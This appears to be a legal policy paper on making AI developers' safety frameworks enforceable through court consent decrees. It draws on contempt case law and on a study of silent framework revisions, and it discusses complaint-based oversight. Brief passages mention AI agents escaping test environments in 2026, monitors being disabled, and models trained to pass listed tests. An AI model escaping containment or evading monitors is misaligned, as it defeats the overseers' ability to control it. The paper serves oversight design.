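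The court did so after imagining an attempt to enforce the order, in which the FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge requires x anyway, the judge changes the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD broke it. The FTC could then return to ask for other measures, one at a time, until the court was managing the company.

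The order was precise about almost everything except security. The text, which Judge Tjoflat appended to the opinion, required an independent assessment every two years for twenty years, each finished within 60 days of the end of the period it covered. It listed the certificates an assessor could hold and required LabMD to send the first assessment by overnight courier, not by the US Postal Service. The order still failed because its central requirement was that LabMD's security be reasonable.

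A duty to keep risk "acceptable" would fail in the same way, and frameworks use the word. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately implement the required safeguards. Since June 2026, xAI's framework has included a test of whether each systemic risk is acceptable. At a contempt hearing, the company's and the state's experts would disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. The judge would have even less guidance than in *LabMD*, because data security has established standards and accredited assessors.

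*LabMD* binds only the federal courts of three southern states, and the company in that case had fought the order. A court would have less sympathy for a developer that called the word "acceptable" vague after negotiating it itself, but the state would still have to prove what the word meant. The court in *LabMD* also indicated that it could have enforced an order to make sure that employees could not install unauthorised programs. In response, the FTC began in 2019 to name particular safeguards in its data-security orders, such as yearly staff training and encryption.

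### A decree means what its text says

The leading case suggests that a state cannot count on a judge to fill gaps in a decree by looking at its purpose. In 1920 the five largest American meatpackers, including Armour, agreed to a decree that kept them out of the grocery business. It barred Armour from selling a long list of foods or owning any interest in a company that sold them. Half a century later Greyhound, a bus company with subsidiaries that sold food, bought most of Armour, and the government asked a court to undo the purchase.

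The government lost *United States v. Armour & Co.* by four votes to three. Marshall (1971) accepted that the government may have wanted a complete separation, but the decree's words barred Armour from owning a grocer, not a grocer from owning Armour. He reasoned that a decree has no purpose of its own because the parties who bargained over it had opposite purposes, so its scope must be found "within its four corners". He added that the government would have had a persuasive argument if the relevant paragraph had also bound the controlling shareholders' "successors and assigns", a phrase the parties had used elsewhere in the decree.

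Courts will consider some context when they interpret a consent decree. In a 1975 case about a bakery company, Justice Brennan's opinion for the Supreme Court used an appendix to the parties' agreement to interpret an FTC consent order. Courts also rarely tolerate attempts to evade a decree. The defendant in Judge Barkett's case had agreed to stop selling its rehydration drink for children, Naturalyte, in square bottles like those of its rival Pedialyte. It then supplied the same drink in the same bottles to a supermarket chain, under the chain's own label. The court held the defendant in contempt and made it pay about $180,000, because a judgment need not list every possible way to violate it.

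How far a court may go beyond the text of an injunction is now before the Supreme Court. A 2021 injunction barred Apple from prohibiting app developers from linking to other ways to pay. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% fee on the resulting purchases, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, internal documents showed that Apple had worked out how much inconvenience would make developers give up on links. The injunction did not mention fees, but the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of contempt in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025) because Apple had violated the injunction's "spirit".

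Apple (2026) asked the Supreme Court to rule that contempt requires an order that clearly forbids the precise conduct. The Court agreed in June to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). In November a coalition led by Utah urged it to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The Apple order followed a trial rather than a settlement, so *Armour* gives a developer under a consent decree an even better argument for reading the order by its text alone. Anyone drafting a safety decree now should assume that courts will enforce only its written terms.

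### Frameworks that keep changing

Even if a framework contained commands precise enough for a judge to enforce, the developer could still rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Each commitment was coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength (from "must" to "may", for example), disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

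The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. They also added 173 new commitments. They gave some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, including additions. The companies clearly identified 36% of those changes, mentioned 34% only in general terms, and did not mention the other 30%. xAI explained none of its four revisions.

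The figures on whether changes strengthened or weakened commitments are more reliable than those on disclosure, because repeat runs by AI models agreed closely about what had changed but less about whether the company had announced it. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no other person coded the texts independently. Companies clearly announced 48% of strengthenings and only 30% of weakenings, but the share they didn't mention at all was about the same for both. The count also gives trivial and grave weakenings equal weight, but some of the changes are ones a decree would need to prevent. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", over 2020–2024 rates. It then deleted the number and announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

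The parties to a decree therefore have to choose which version of the framework counts. They can attach a dated copy and freeze its terms, so that the developer cannot weaken its duties on its own and the judge knows which text applies. But Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A decree that froze the February text would have been four versions behind the company's current policy by the summer, and the company would have needed the court's permission to replace an obsolete test.

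The alternative is to order the developer to follow its framework "as amended". Testing could then keep up with the models, but the developer could escape any duty by deleting that duty from the framework. The order would also depend on an outside document, which is what defeated the prisoners in Virginia. A workable compromise is to spell out a few duties in the decree itself and leave the rest of the framework outside it. The developer may then revise the framework as long as the new version does not contradict the decree.

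Zhu proposes that developers who revise a commitment list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California requires developers to give reasons for a change but not to provide such a list. A marked-up copy of the old text, which Anthropic publishes for most of its revisions, would provide much of this information. When Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three.

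### Three promises, rewritten

Larkmoor is an invented developer whose framework contains three typical promises. The table shows each promise rewritten as a term that a judge could enforce. Annex A lists the tests and Annex B lists the approved computer systems. Both annexes are physically part of the decree.

| | Safety report | Testing before internal deployment | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
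| Original promise | "We publish a safety report with each major release." | "We test our models thoroughly before we use them ourselves." | "We secure our weights in proportion to the risk." |
| Trigger | Larkmoor gives anyone outside the company access to a new model | Larkmoor is about to begin internal deployment of a new model | Larkmoor stores or moves the weights of any model that the decree covers |
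| Act | Publish the result of every test in Annex A, and name any test it skipped | Run every test in Annex A on the version it will deploy, and sign a decision to deploy or not | Keep copies only on systems in Annex B, and have two people approve each transfer |
| Deadline | Before access begins | Within the 30 days before deployment begins | Approval before each transfer; notice to the decree plaintiff within 72 hours of an unapproved one |
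| Responsible officer | Chief safety officer | Head of research | Chief information security officer |
| Record, kept for five years | The report and the raw results behind it | Test logs, the signed decision and a digital fingerprint of the model | A log of every access, transfer and approval |

A judge could decide most disputes under these terms from dates and logs, for example by checking whether the report was online when customers got the model. The terms drop the word "major" because Larkmoor would have decided which releases were major. They list what the report must contain because otherwise a single reassuring page would count as a report.

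The digital fingerprint in the testing term is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights change. It lets an outsider confirm that Larkmoor tested the model it deployed and not an earlier, safer version. The term requires Larkmoor to test the model and record a decision, but it does not require the model to pass. To require a pass, the parties would have to add a score above which the head of research may not approve deployment until Larkmoor has installed listed safeguards. Larkmoor would resist this addition more than any term in the table, because no other term could stop a product.

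It is better to order precautions within Larkmoor's control than to require, as the parties could have, that nobody ever steal the weights. That requirement would be perfectly specific, but it would make Larkmoor answerable for the skill of foreign spies. A court considering contempt also asks whether the defendant was able to comply.

Naming an officer prevents the common defence that the job was somebody else's. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction also binds a company's officers and employees if they have actual notice of it, so the decree should require Larkmoor to give each named officer a copy, as the LabMD order did for managers.

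### Definitions that a developer could exploit

These terms depend on what counts as a new model, and developers constantly fine-tune their models, distil them into smaller ones and connect them to new tools. A definition based on the model's name would let Larkmoor skip the tests by keeping the old name, while one that covers any change to the weights would make it repeat all of Annex A for a trivial fix.

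The companies' own frameworks offer something in between. Anthropic's policy used to require a full assessment when a model had gained fourfold in effective compute or accumulated six months of fine-tuning. Zhu found that the company dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026 without saying so. A decree could restore both triggers, apply whichever comes first, and add another for any new permission to act on computer systems outside the company. The annex would have to show how to calculate effective compute, because the adjustment for better algorithms is open to dispute. The decree should also cover copies and offshoots. Under OpenAI's framework, a distilled or fine-tuned version of a model below its "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no extra safeguards. That default is sensible for routine changes, but not for fine-tuning that teaches the model to find security flaws.

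Internal deployment is harder to define because it has no launch date. Engineers try out a half-trained model, find it useful and keep using it. Larkmoor could call them all testers and claim that deployment never began. The definition should therefore depend on how the model is used. Internal deployment could begin when anyone uses the model for a purpose other than the tests in Annex A, including to write the company's code or produce training data for its successor. A limit on the number of testers would also help. Even this definition would not cover the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, because those models were still being tested. The decree would need a separate term on containment, such as a ban on connecting test systems to the internet without the security officer's written approval.

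If Larkmoor must report only incidents that cause "significant harm", it decides which incidents are serious, and it can conclude that a break-in which damaged nothing was insignificant. The decree could instead list the events to report: a model gains access to a system outside an approved list, someone disables a required monitor, or weights move without approval. The 72 hours should run from when any employee or automated alert first records the event. Otherwise Larkmoor could delay starting the clock until a committee had classified it. This list will produce many routine reports, and Larkmoor could send those about events where nothing left its own systems in weekly batches.

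The Greyhound purchase suggests another loophole. Larkmoor could license its weights to an affiliate that never signed the decree, which could then release the model untested. The decree should bind successors and affiliates by name and forbid Larkmoor from transferring weights to anyone who has not accepted the same duties. The parties could also add a general ban on evading the decree, but they shouldn't rely on it because it would be rather vague.

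### When precise terms go stale

Developers will object, with some justification, that terms this detailed go out of date as models change. Precise terms can also reward superficial compliance. Until June 2026, xAI's framework said the company would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Any judge could have applied that threshold, but it required very little. The qualitative standard that replaced it may be stricter, but a court could not determine whether it is. A developer can also train its models to do well on the listed tests without making them any safer.

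The best answer is to put the duties that will last in the decree itself and the tests and scores, which age quickly, in the dated annex. A duty to test before deployment, put an officer's name to the decision and keep the logs will make as much sense in five years as it does now. The parties review the annex every six months, with a marked-up copy of each change. The Fifth Circuit cited with approval an order that let a university tell the court about circumstances that would frustrate compliance. Larkmoor could have a similar right to give notice that a test had become useless.

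Good records also make it easier to expose box-ticking. If Larkmoor's logs show that it ran a dangerous-capability test for ten minutes on a model that needed hours to do the task, the state can ask for a minimum running time in the next annex. The state probably could not win a contempt ruling over the old test, because Larkmoor did what the text required.

The standards in an annex still need to be specific. If Annex A called only for "appropriate" tests, the order would have the same defect as the one in LabMD. The parties also need a rule for when they cannot agree on a new annex. If the old one stays in force, Larkmoor cannot weaken its tests, but it can refuse to replace tests that are no longer adequate for its models. The decree should therefore give someone other than Larkmoor the power to break a deadlock, and set a deadline for the decision.

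## How a violation reaches the judge

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, has signed a decree with a state and then breaks the term on internal deployment. Its engineers start using a new model to write company code on March 1, but nobody runs the tests in Annex A until April. The term is precise, and anyone with the logs could prove the breach in minutes. Still, nothing happens to Larkmoor on March 1 because the judge doesn't know about the breach. Several people have to act before the judge can, and the process can stop at any of them.

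### From the breach to the courtroom

Somebody has to notice that tests are missing, realise that this matters and tell the state. Once officials suspect a breach, they can usually investigate without the judge's help. Live Nation's 2010 decree had a section on compliance inspections, and TikTok's 2019 order gave the government similar powers. These powers are better for confirming a suspicion than for forming one, because officials have to know what to ask for.

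The state would then ask Larkmoor for an explanation, and many disputes end at this stage with a promise to do better. If this one did not, the state would file a motion asking the judge to order Larkmoor to show cause, meaning to explain why the court should not hold it in contempt. Such a motion is much faster than a new lawsuit.

The shortcut is available only if the court kept its power over the settlement. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1994, the trial judge had not done this. He had heard the terms in his chambers and signed the dismissal, but his order neither contained the terms nor reserved jurisdiction over them. A judge can also act too late. The Second Circuit refused to let a court enforce a 1985 settlement with the United States because the judge had signed the agreement more than three weeks after dismissing the case.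 A sentence in Larkmoor's decree reserving the court's jurisdiction would prevent the problem.

Next, the state needs evidence. Its inspection rights may produce enough, and the judge can order more. In the dispute over Apple's 27% fee on purchases made through outside links, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held hearings in 2024 and then ordered Apple to hand over internal documents on how it had planned its response to her injunction. The documents contradicted the testimony of an Apple finance executive, who she found had lied under oath. Without them, the parties would have argued about whether the fee was reasonable, and Apple might have won.

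### What the state has to prove

To establish civil contempt in federal court, the state must show that there was a valid and clear order, and that Larkmoor knew of it and disobeyed it. The state must usually prove this by clear and convincing evidence. That standard has no agreed number, but it is well above the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case and below the proof beyond reasonable doubt of a criminal one.

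Strong evidence of what Larkmoor did is not enough if the order's meaning is uncertain. The leading case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). A bankruptcy court order had released Bradley Taggart from most of his debts. His former business partners still pursued him for about $45,000 in lawyers' fees, believing the order did not cover those fees. The bankruptcy court held the partners in contempt because they knew of the order and intended the acts that violated it. An appeals court disagreed, reasoning that an honest belief that the order did not apply was a complete defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

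The justices unanimously rejected both approaches. They held that a judge should not find civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. The test is objective, so Larkmoor's sincere belief that it had complied would not protect it. But it would escape contempt if it could reasonably argue that the March model was an update and not a "new model" under the decree, even if the judge thought the state's reading better. This gives drafters a strong reason to spend time on defining such terms.

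The Supreme Court left some room for judges to be stricter or more lenient. A company with a record of persistent violations may have to bear the burden of any uncertainty in the order, and good faith can reduce a sanction even where it does not prevent one. The justices rejected a stricter test because cautious creditors would keep asking courts in advance whether a debt was covered, causing expense and delay. That reasoning fits an AI developer less well. If Larkmoor is unsure whether it must test a model, asking before deployment would be much better than acting on a convenient reading. A decree could therefore require Larkmoor to treat a doubtful model as new until the state or the court agrees otherwise.

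The Justice Department has written new terms into its antitrust decrees to make both the facts and the meaning easier to prove. Under these terms, it need only show that a violation was more likely than not. In January 2018 Makan Delrahim, then the head of its Antitrust Division, called them "non-negotiable", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2018). That November, in *November Rain*, a speech to antitrust lawyers, Delrahim (2018) said that every decree of the previous 13 months had included them. The defendant must also repay the government's enforcement costs, and the government may seek one extension of the decree after a violation. A court may enforce any provision stated specifically and in reasonable detail, even if it is ambiguous on its face. Jones Day's *DOJ Toughens Antitrust Consent Decree Enforcement* (2018) pointed out that the FTC's settlements had nothing similar at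 the time.

The lower standard of proof helps most when a case depends on motive. For example, there is rarely overwhelming evidence of whether a concert promoter avoided an arena to punish it or because the dates did not suit. If the dispute is over whether Larkmoor ran a test before March 1, complete logs would settle it under either standard. A state should still ask for the lower standard, because logs go missing. But for a small attorney general's office facing one of the richest companies in the world, the repayment of costs may be worth more.

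State courts can be harder on the plaintiff. Courts in Iowa and California treat contempt as partly criminal and require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and California also caps the ordinary fine for contempt at $1,000. That standard of proof would make a decree in Iowa's suit against OpenAI difficult to enforce by contempt alone, so the parties would need to write other remedies into it.

### Punishing a breach that is already over

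By the time of a hearing in June, Larkmoor has run the tests, and it is no longer obvious what the judge can do. Civil contempt is meant to make a party comply or to compensate anyone its disobedience harmed. Justia's *The Contempt Power* describes criminal contempt as "a vindication of the authority of the courts". *Federal Contempt of Court* describes an old Supreme Court rule of thumb that civil contempt suits a defendant who has not done what the order required, while criminal contempt suits one who has already done what it forbade.

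Larkmoor's breach started as the first kind and became more like the second. A daily fine until it ran the tests would have worked in March, but now there is nothing left to force it to do. Compensation requires a loss, and nobody lost anything from an untested model that caused no accident. The judge could tighten the decree and make Larkmoor pay the state's legal costs. A fine meant purely as punishment would require a criminal proceeding, with proof beyond reasonable doubt that Larkmoor broke the order wilfully.

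Calling a large fine civil does not remove the right to a jury. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had told a striking union in advance how much he would fine it for each breach of his injunction, and the fines payable to the public reached $52 million. The Supreme Court held that the fines were criminal and that the union had a right to a jury. The union had not agreed to those fines, so the decision does not rule out penalties that a company accepts in a decree. It makes such penalties more useful, because many safety violations will be over before anyone reaches a courtroom.

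### What "not self-executing" means

The duties in a consent decree apply without anyone asking the court to enforce them. Larkmoor had to test its models from the day the judge signed. But a breach has no consequence until someone asks the court for one, which is why lawyers often say that consent decrees are not self-executing. Courts have no inspectors. A federal judge has several hundred other cases and a few clerks, who research the law. The judge learns the facts of each case almost entirely from what the parties file.

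Live Nation's 2010 decree shows the usual wording. The court kept jurisdiction so that "any party" could apply for orders to enforce the terms or punish violations, according to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020). The decree would expire automatically after ten years unless the court extended it, but any penalty for violating it required a motion.

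The government also depends on informants. In 2020 the Department of Justice set up an office to enforce its antitrust decrees and published an email address for reporting concerns. According to Next TV's *DOJ Creates Consent Decree Enforcement Division*, the office would be the point of contact for anyone with information on possible violations. This arrangement makes sense when the people with information are customers and rivals who read the trade press.

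A judge can act without waiting for a motion. She can order the parties to file status reports, call them in for a hearing, appoint a special master (an outside expert who investigates or supervises for the court), or demand an explanation from the defendant. She can also start criminal contempt proceedings. The Supreme Court noted in *Kokkonen* that courts have inherent authority to appoint a lawyer to investigate and prosecute the violation of an order. Under the federal rules, the judge normally asks the government's prosecutors first and appoints someone else if they decline. Judge Gonzalez Rogers followed this procedure when she referred Apple to federal prosecutors.

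In practice a judge needs a reason to do most of these things, and the reason usually comes from a party. In the main precedent on appointed prosecutors, for example, a family of handbag makers had settled with Vuitton and accepted an injunction against selling imitations. Vuitton's investigators caught them in a sting, and its lawyers brought the evidence to the judge, who appointed those same lawyers to prosecute. In 1987 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the prosecutor should not work for the injured company. The court did have the power to start a prosecution, but it used that power only because Vuitton had paid for an investigation.

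A judge can order status reports at the outset, without suspecting a violation. The reports change when the judge hears about compliance but not where the information comes from. If Larkmoor writes the report and nobody at the state can check it, the judge will know only what Larkmoor chose to include.

### Who may complain

The people whom a decree protects usually cannot enforce it. The rule is best known from the Supreme Court's *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). An antitrust decree required the successor to Blue Chip, a trading-stamp company, to offer shares to retailers that had used its service. Manor Drug Stores, one such retailer, claimed that the successor had written an overly pessimistic prospectus so that retailers would refuse a bargain. The Court held that Manor could not sue for securities fraud because it had never bought the shares. Manor could not rely on the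 decree either, because those who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if it was meant to benefit them.

The rule is even older in antitrust cases. Later opinions cite the Supreme Court's *Buckeye Coal & Ry. Co. v. Hocking Valley Ry. Co.* (1925) for the principle that the United States alone must speak for the public interest. A reasonable argument for the rule is that a government that settles a case wants to control the settlement, and a company would concede less if thousands of strangers could take it back to court.

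Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives non-parties a narrow way to enforce a decree. When an order grants relief for somebody who is not a party, that person may enforce it by the same procedure as a party. Some courts have let the intended beneficiaries of a decree use this rule. In 1992, for example, the Ninth Circuit allowed Arizona prisoners to enforce a decree about their prison. But that court presumes that outsiders benefit only incidentally from a decree the government has obtained, unless the text clearly says otherwise. In 2008 it refused to let the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes enforce a decree between the federal government and FMC, a chemical company with a phosphorus plant on their reservation. The tribes had a much more direct interest in that plant than most people will have in an AI developer's test results.

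Under a safety decree, then, an evaluator whom Larkmoor locks out, or a rival that learns of a skipped test, can complain to the state but can't ask the judge to enforce the decree. Either could go to court if the decree named them and expressly gave them that right. Larkmoor would resist naming a rival, with some reason, since competitors may sue to cause trouble. It might agree to let an evaluator enforce only the terms on the evaluator's own access. Having several states as plaintiffs is simpler, because any one of them can file a motion if the others lose interest.

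### Five orders in practice

Real orders against technology and entertainment companies have a mixed record. Two of the five orders below came from the FTC rather than a judge, so they show how violations come to light but not how well contempt works.

| Order | Type | Who noticed | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 (privacy) | Agency order | Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student | Six months from his findings to the settlement | $22.5 million penalty |
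| Twitter, 2011 (security and privacy) | Agency order | Twitter itself disclosed the misuse of phone numbers; a former executive later alleged wider failures | Nine years from the start of the misuse to the penalty | $150 million penalty and a stricter order |
| Live Nation, 2010 (ticketing) | Court order, by consent | Concert venues | Seven years from the first alleged violation to the department's action | Longer decree, a monitor and $3 million in costs |
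| TikTok, 2019 (children's privacy) | Court order, by consent | Advocacy groups and an FTC compliance review | Four years from the groups' complaint to the lawsuit | A new lawsuit; the department later sought to lift the 2019 order |
| Apple, 2021 (app payments) | Court order, after a trial | Epic Games, the rival that had sued | Two months to a motion, 15 to a ruling | Contempt finding, now before the Supreme Court |

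A table like this makes enforcement look better than it is because it cannot include violations that nobody noticed. The differences between the cases are still informative.

Google's violation took place on other people's computers. Its advertising code sent an invisible form that made Apple's Safari browser accept tracking cookies it would normally have blocked. Mayer discovered this by examining what his own browser received, and a second researcher, working for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the code in advertisements on 22 of the 100 most popular websites. Google did not dispute the technical facts for long. The FTC had access to the same browsers and websites, but an outsider discovered the violation.

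People outside Twitter could not see its violation. Between 2013 and 2019 the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. A user who saw a well-targeted ad could not tell why they had been shown it. The practice became public when Twitter announced it in October 2019, and the penalty followed in May 2022. Facebook also breached its 2012 order for years before press reports about the data firm Cambridge Analytica prompted an investigation.

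In TikTok's case, outsiders could see part of the problem. In May 2020, a coalition of advocacy groups told the FTC that videos by children under 13 were still on the app, a year after the company had agreed to delete such data. The groups could not ask the court to act because they were not parties. The government's 2024 complaint contained details they could not have found, including an allegation that moderators at times spent five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. The records that TikTok allegedly failed to keep would have made the other violations easier to prove.

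The venues that Live Nation allegedly mistreated knew what was happening to them but mostly kept quiet. The 2010 decree let the concert promoter merge with Ticketmaster on condition that it did not withhold concerts from venues that used another ticket seller. The Department of Justice alleged that six venues had suffered threats or retaliation. Live Nation had expected to bring one of them three or four shows a year, but brought none in the twelve months after the venue chose a competitor of Ticketmaster in 2017. An executive at another said Ticketmaster's president had warned him that the response would be "nuclear" and had told him he would deny saying so. At a third, which had refused to switch back to Ticketmaster, Live Nation's concerts fell by almost half between 2011 and 2015. Live Nation denied violating the decree.

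Each of these venues had an obvious grievance, but complaining risked losing concerts from Live Nation, the largest source of them in the country, and a single concert can earn a venue hundreds of thousands of dollars. The department acted in December 2019, seven months before the decree would have expired, and withheld the venues' names from its public filing to protect them. Wolters Kluwer's *U.S. moves to modify, extend antitrust consent decree with Live Nation/Ticketmaster* reported that the department considered this its most significant enforcement of an existing antitrust decree in 20 years. Yet Live Nation paid no fine for the earlier conduct, and the court did not find it in contempt. The company agreed to changes to the decree, and the judge entered them early in 2020, as the Department of Justice's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020)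 announced.

Many of the changes were meant to produce better complaints. Live Nation had to send every venue a copy of the decree at the start of ticketing negotiations, with a letter encouraging it to contact the department about violations, and had to waive any contract term that required the venue to tell Live Nation about the contact. It also had to report potential violations within seven days of learning of them. The department gained the right to bring a case up to four years after the decree ended, to allow for evidence that surfaced late.

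The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that favours strong enforcement, says the department found further and more extensive anticompetitive conduct after 2020, despite these measures. In 2024 the department and a group of states filed a new antitrust suit against Live Nation. The federal government later settled, but most of the states went on to trial, and in April 2026 a jury found that the company had illegally monopolised markets and overcharged buyers by $1.72 a ticket. The verdict was under antitrust law and was not a ruling on the decree, but it does suggest that the decree, even in its stronger form, failed to keep the market competitive. The case also shows the value of having other plaintiffs who can continue when one stops.

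Epic's case against Apple went much better, for several reasons. Apple had to publish its new fee, so Epic learned of it on the day it took effect in January 2024. Epic sold games and ran its own store, so it stood to gain a great deal from cheaper payments. As the winning party, it could go straight to the judge. Apple had little left to threaten it with, because Epic had already left Apple's store in 2020. Epic could also afford the dispute, in which its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has put the company's legal bills at more than $100 million. A consent decree with Epic as the plaintiff would have worked the same way.

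Enforcement on complaint can therefore be quick and effective when an injured party can see the violation, has the right to go to court and can afford to do so. The venues' experience shows that this party must also be able to withstand retaliation from the defendant. Where nobody outside the company meets these conditions, an employee is often the best hope. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022, told federal agencies that July that Twitter had never complied with its 2011 order. He could describe the failures in detail because he had worked on them, and he came forward only after he had lost his job.

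## Why complaints may miss violations at an AI developer

Waiting for complaints can be a sensible way to supervise an organisation. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made the classic defence of this approach in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, where they sought to explain why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time checking on the federal agencies it is supposed to oversee. They distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to learn about an agency's decisions and challenge them, and acts when somebody complains.

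McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms usually worked better. Patrols spend much of their time on harmless conduct and, because they cover only a sample, miss some harmful conduct. Complaints lead Congress to violations that somebody minds, and the people who complain do most of the searching. When a statute is vague, complaints also give Congress a chance to spell out what it meant. On this view, a Congress that rarely inspects its agencies may still be supervising them quite well.

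A judge with several hundred other cases has even more reason than a legislator to wait for complaints, but doing so assumes that the people a violation hurts will notice it. A rancher knows at once when an agency cuts his grazing rights, whereas nobody outside an AI developer would feel any effect on the day it skipped a test. The judge also has to be able to believe the complaint. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) examines when a legislator can learn from an informant, and finds that it helps if the informant wants the same things as the legislator or would be penalized for lying. A rival that complains about a developer may simply want to delay the developer's next model.

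### What complaints miss elsewhere

US labour law is a good test of how well complaints track violations, because the agencies that enforce it rely heavily on workers to report their employers, and researchers can estimate violations by other means. In *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared how often workers in each industry complained with how well employers there complied, under the two main federal statutes on wages and workplace safety. Complaint rates varied a great deal between industries, but compliance explained relatively little of the variation.

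Weil and Pyles's result means that an agency often can't find the worst employers by sending its inspectors to the industries with the most complaints. This is a bigger problem than a shortage of complaints. If every tenth violation led to a complaint, the agency could still find the worst employers this way. In a later report to the Labor Department, *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (2010), Weil wrote that workers in many of the least compliant industries are often the most reluctant to complain, because of their immigration status, ignorance of their rights or fear for their jobs. Similarly, an AI developer that punishes dissent may generate fewer complaints than a more careful competitor whose staff feel safe to speak.

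More recent figures show how few violations reach the government. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) uses a survey that asked retail and food service workers about both violations and complaints. It found that 38% had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency. The violations were self-reported, and some workers may have misjudged what the law required, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between violations and reports to the government. Underpayment may also be easier to notice than a violation at an AI developer, because workers can check their payslips.

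Company fraud is a closer comparison, because the company hides it and few outsiders can see it. Undetected frauds are hard to count, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a natural experiment to estimate how many there are. In late 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the Enron scandal. It had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, which all had to find new auditors while journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) searched them for the next Enron. The study includes only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to this scrutiny.

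Their reasoning starts from a simple identity:

Share of companies committing fraud = share that commit fraud and get caught ÷ chance that a fraud gets caught

Only the frauds that get caught are visible. But if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse, any difference in the share caught afterwards must come from the extra scrutiny. Suppose that 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud. Ordinary scrutiny would then have caught fraud at a third of the rate that intense scrutiny did. Intense scrutiny must have missed some frauds too, so the true chance of detection in ordinary times would be below a third.

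With the real data, the best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It varied with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action. Dyck and colleagues concluded that at least two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method's weak point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, it underestimates ordinary detection. Earlier studies had found no such difference, however, and the economists checked again in their own sample. The data also cover alleged frauds, nearly all of which were settled.

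Probably fewer than a third of skipped safety tests would come to light. Public companies have outside auditors by law, shareholders who lose money when a fraud comes out, and lawyers who search for someone to sue whenever a share price drops sharply. Nobody has a comparable reason to look for a missing test log. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three economists, examined every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that even the obvious watchdogs (investors, the SEC and auditors) could not be relied on to expose fraud, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the frauds.

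### Who could see a broken safety promise

Some of a developer's promises are much easier to check from outside than others. The table sorts typical decree terms by who could notice a breach.

| Who could notice | Typical terms | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Publish a safety report before each release; publish every change to the safety framework | A missing or late document |
| Customers, rivals and outside testers | Keep certain safeguards on released models; give evaluators access; share information about security flaws | A model that answers requests it should refuse, or information that stops arriving |
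| Victims | Keep agents out of other organisations' systems | An intrusion, if their own security is good enough to detect it |
| Insiders only | Test models before internal deployment; limit what unreleased models may do; protect weights | Missing logs, unapproved uses or lax access rules |

The first kind of breach needs no investigation. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone could look for these documents online.

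Even when a decree requires a company to publish a safety report, outsiders can check only that the report exists. They can't tell whether the company ran the tests described in it or left out a bad result.

Customers and rivals can test a released model directly, and many do. If a developer promises that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, an outside researcher can spend an afternoon trying to make it help. But the developer may run a different version internally, with fewer safeguards, and testing the public version would not reveal this. An evaluator who loses promised access will know immediately, but losing access doesn't show whether the developer has broken its other commitments.

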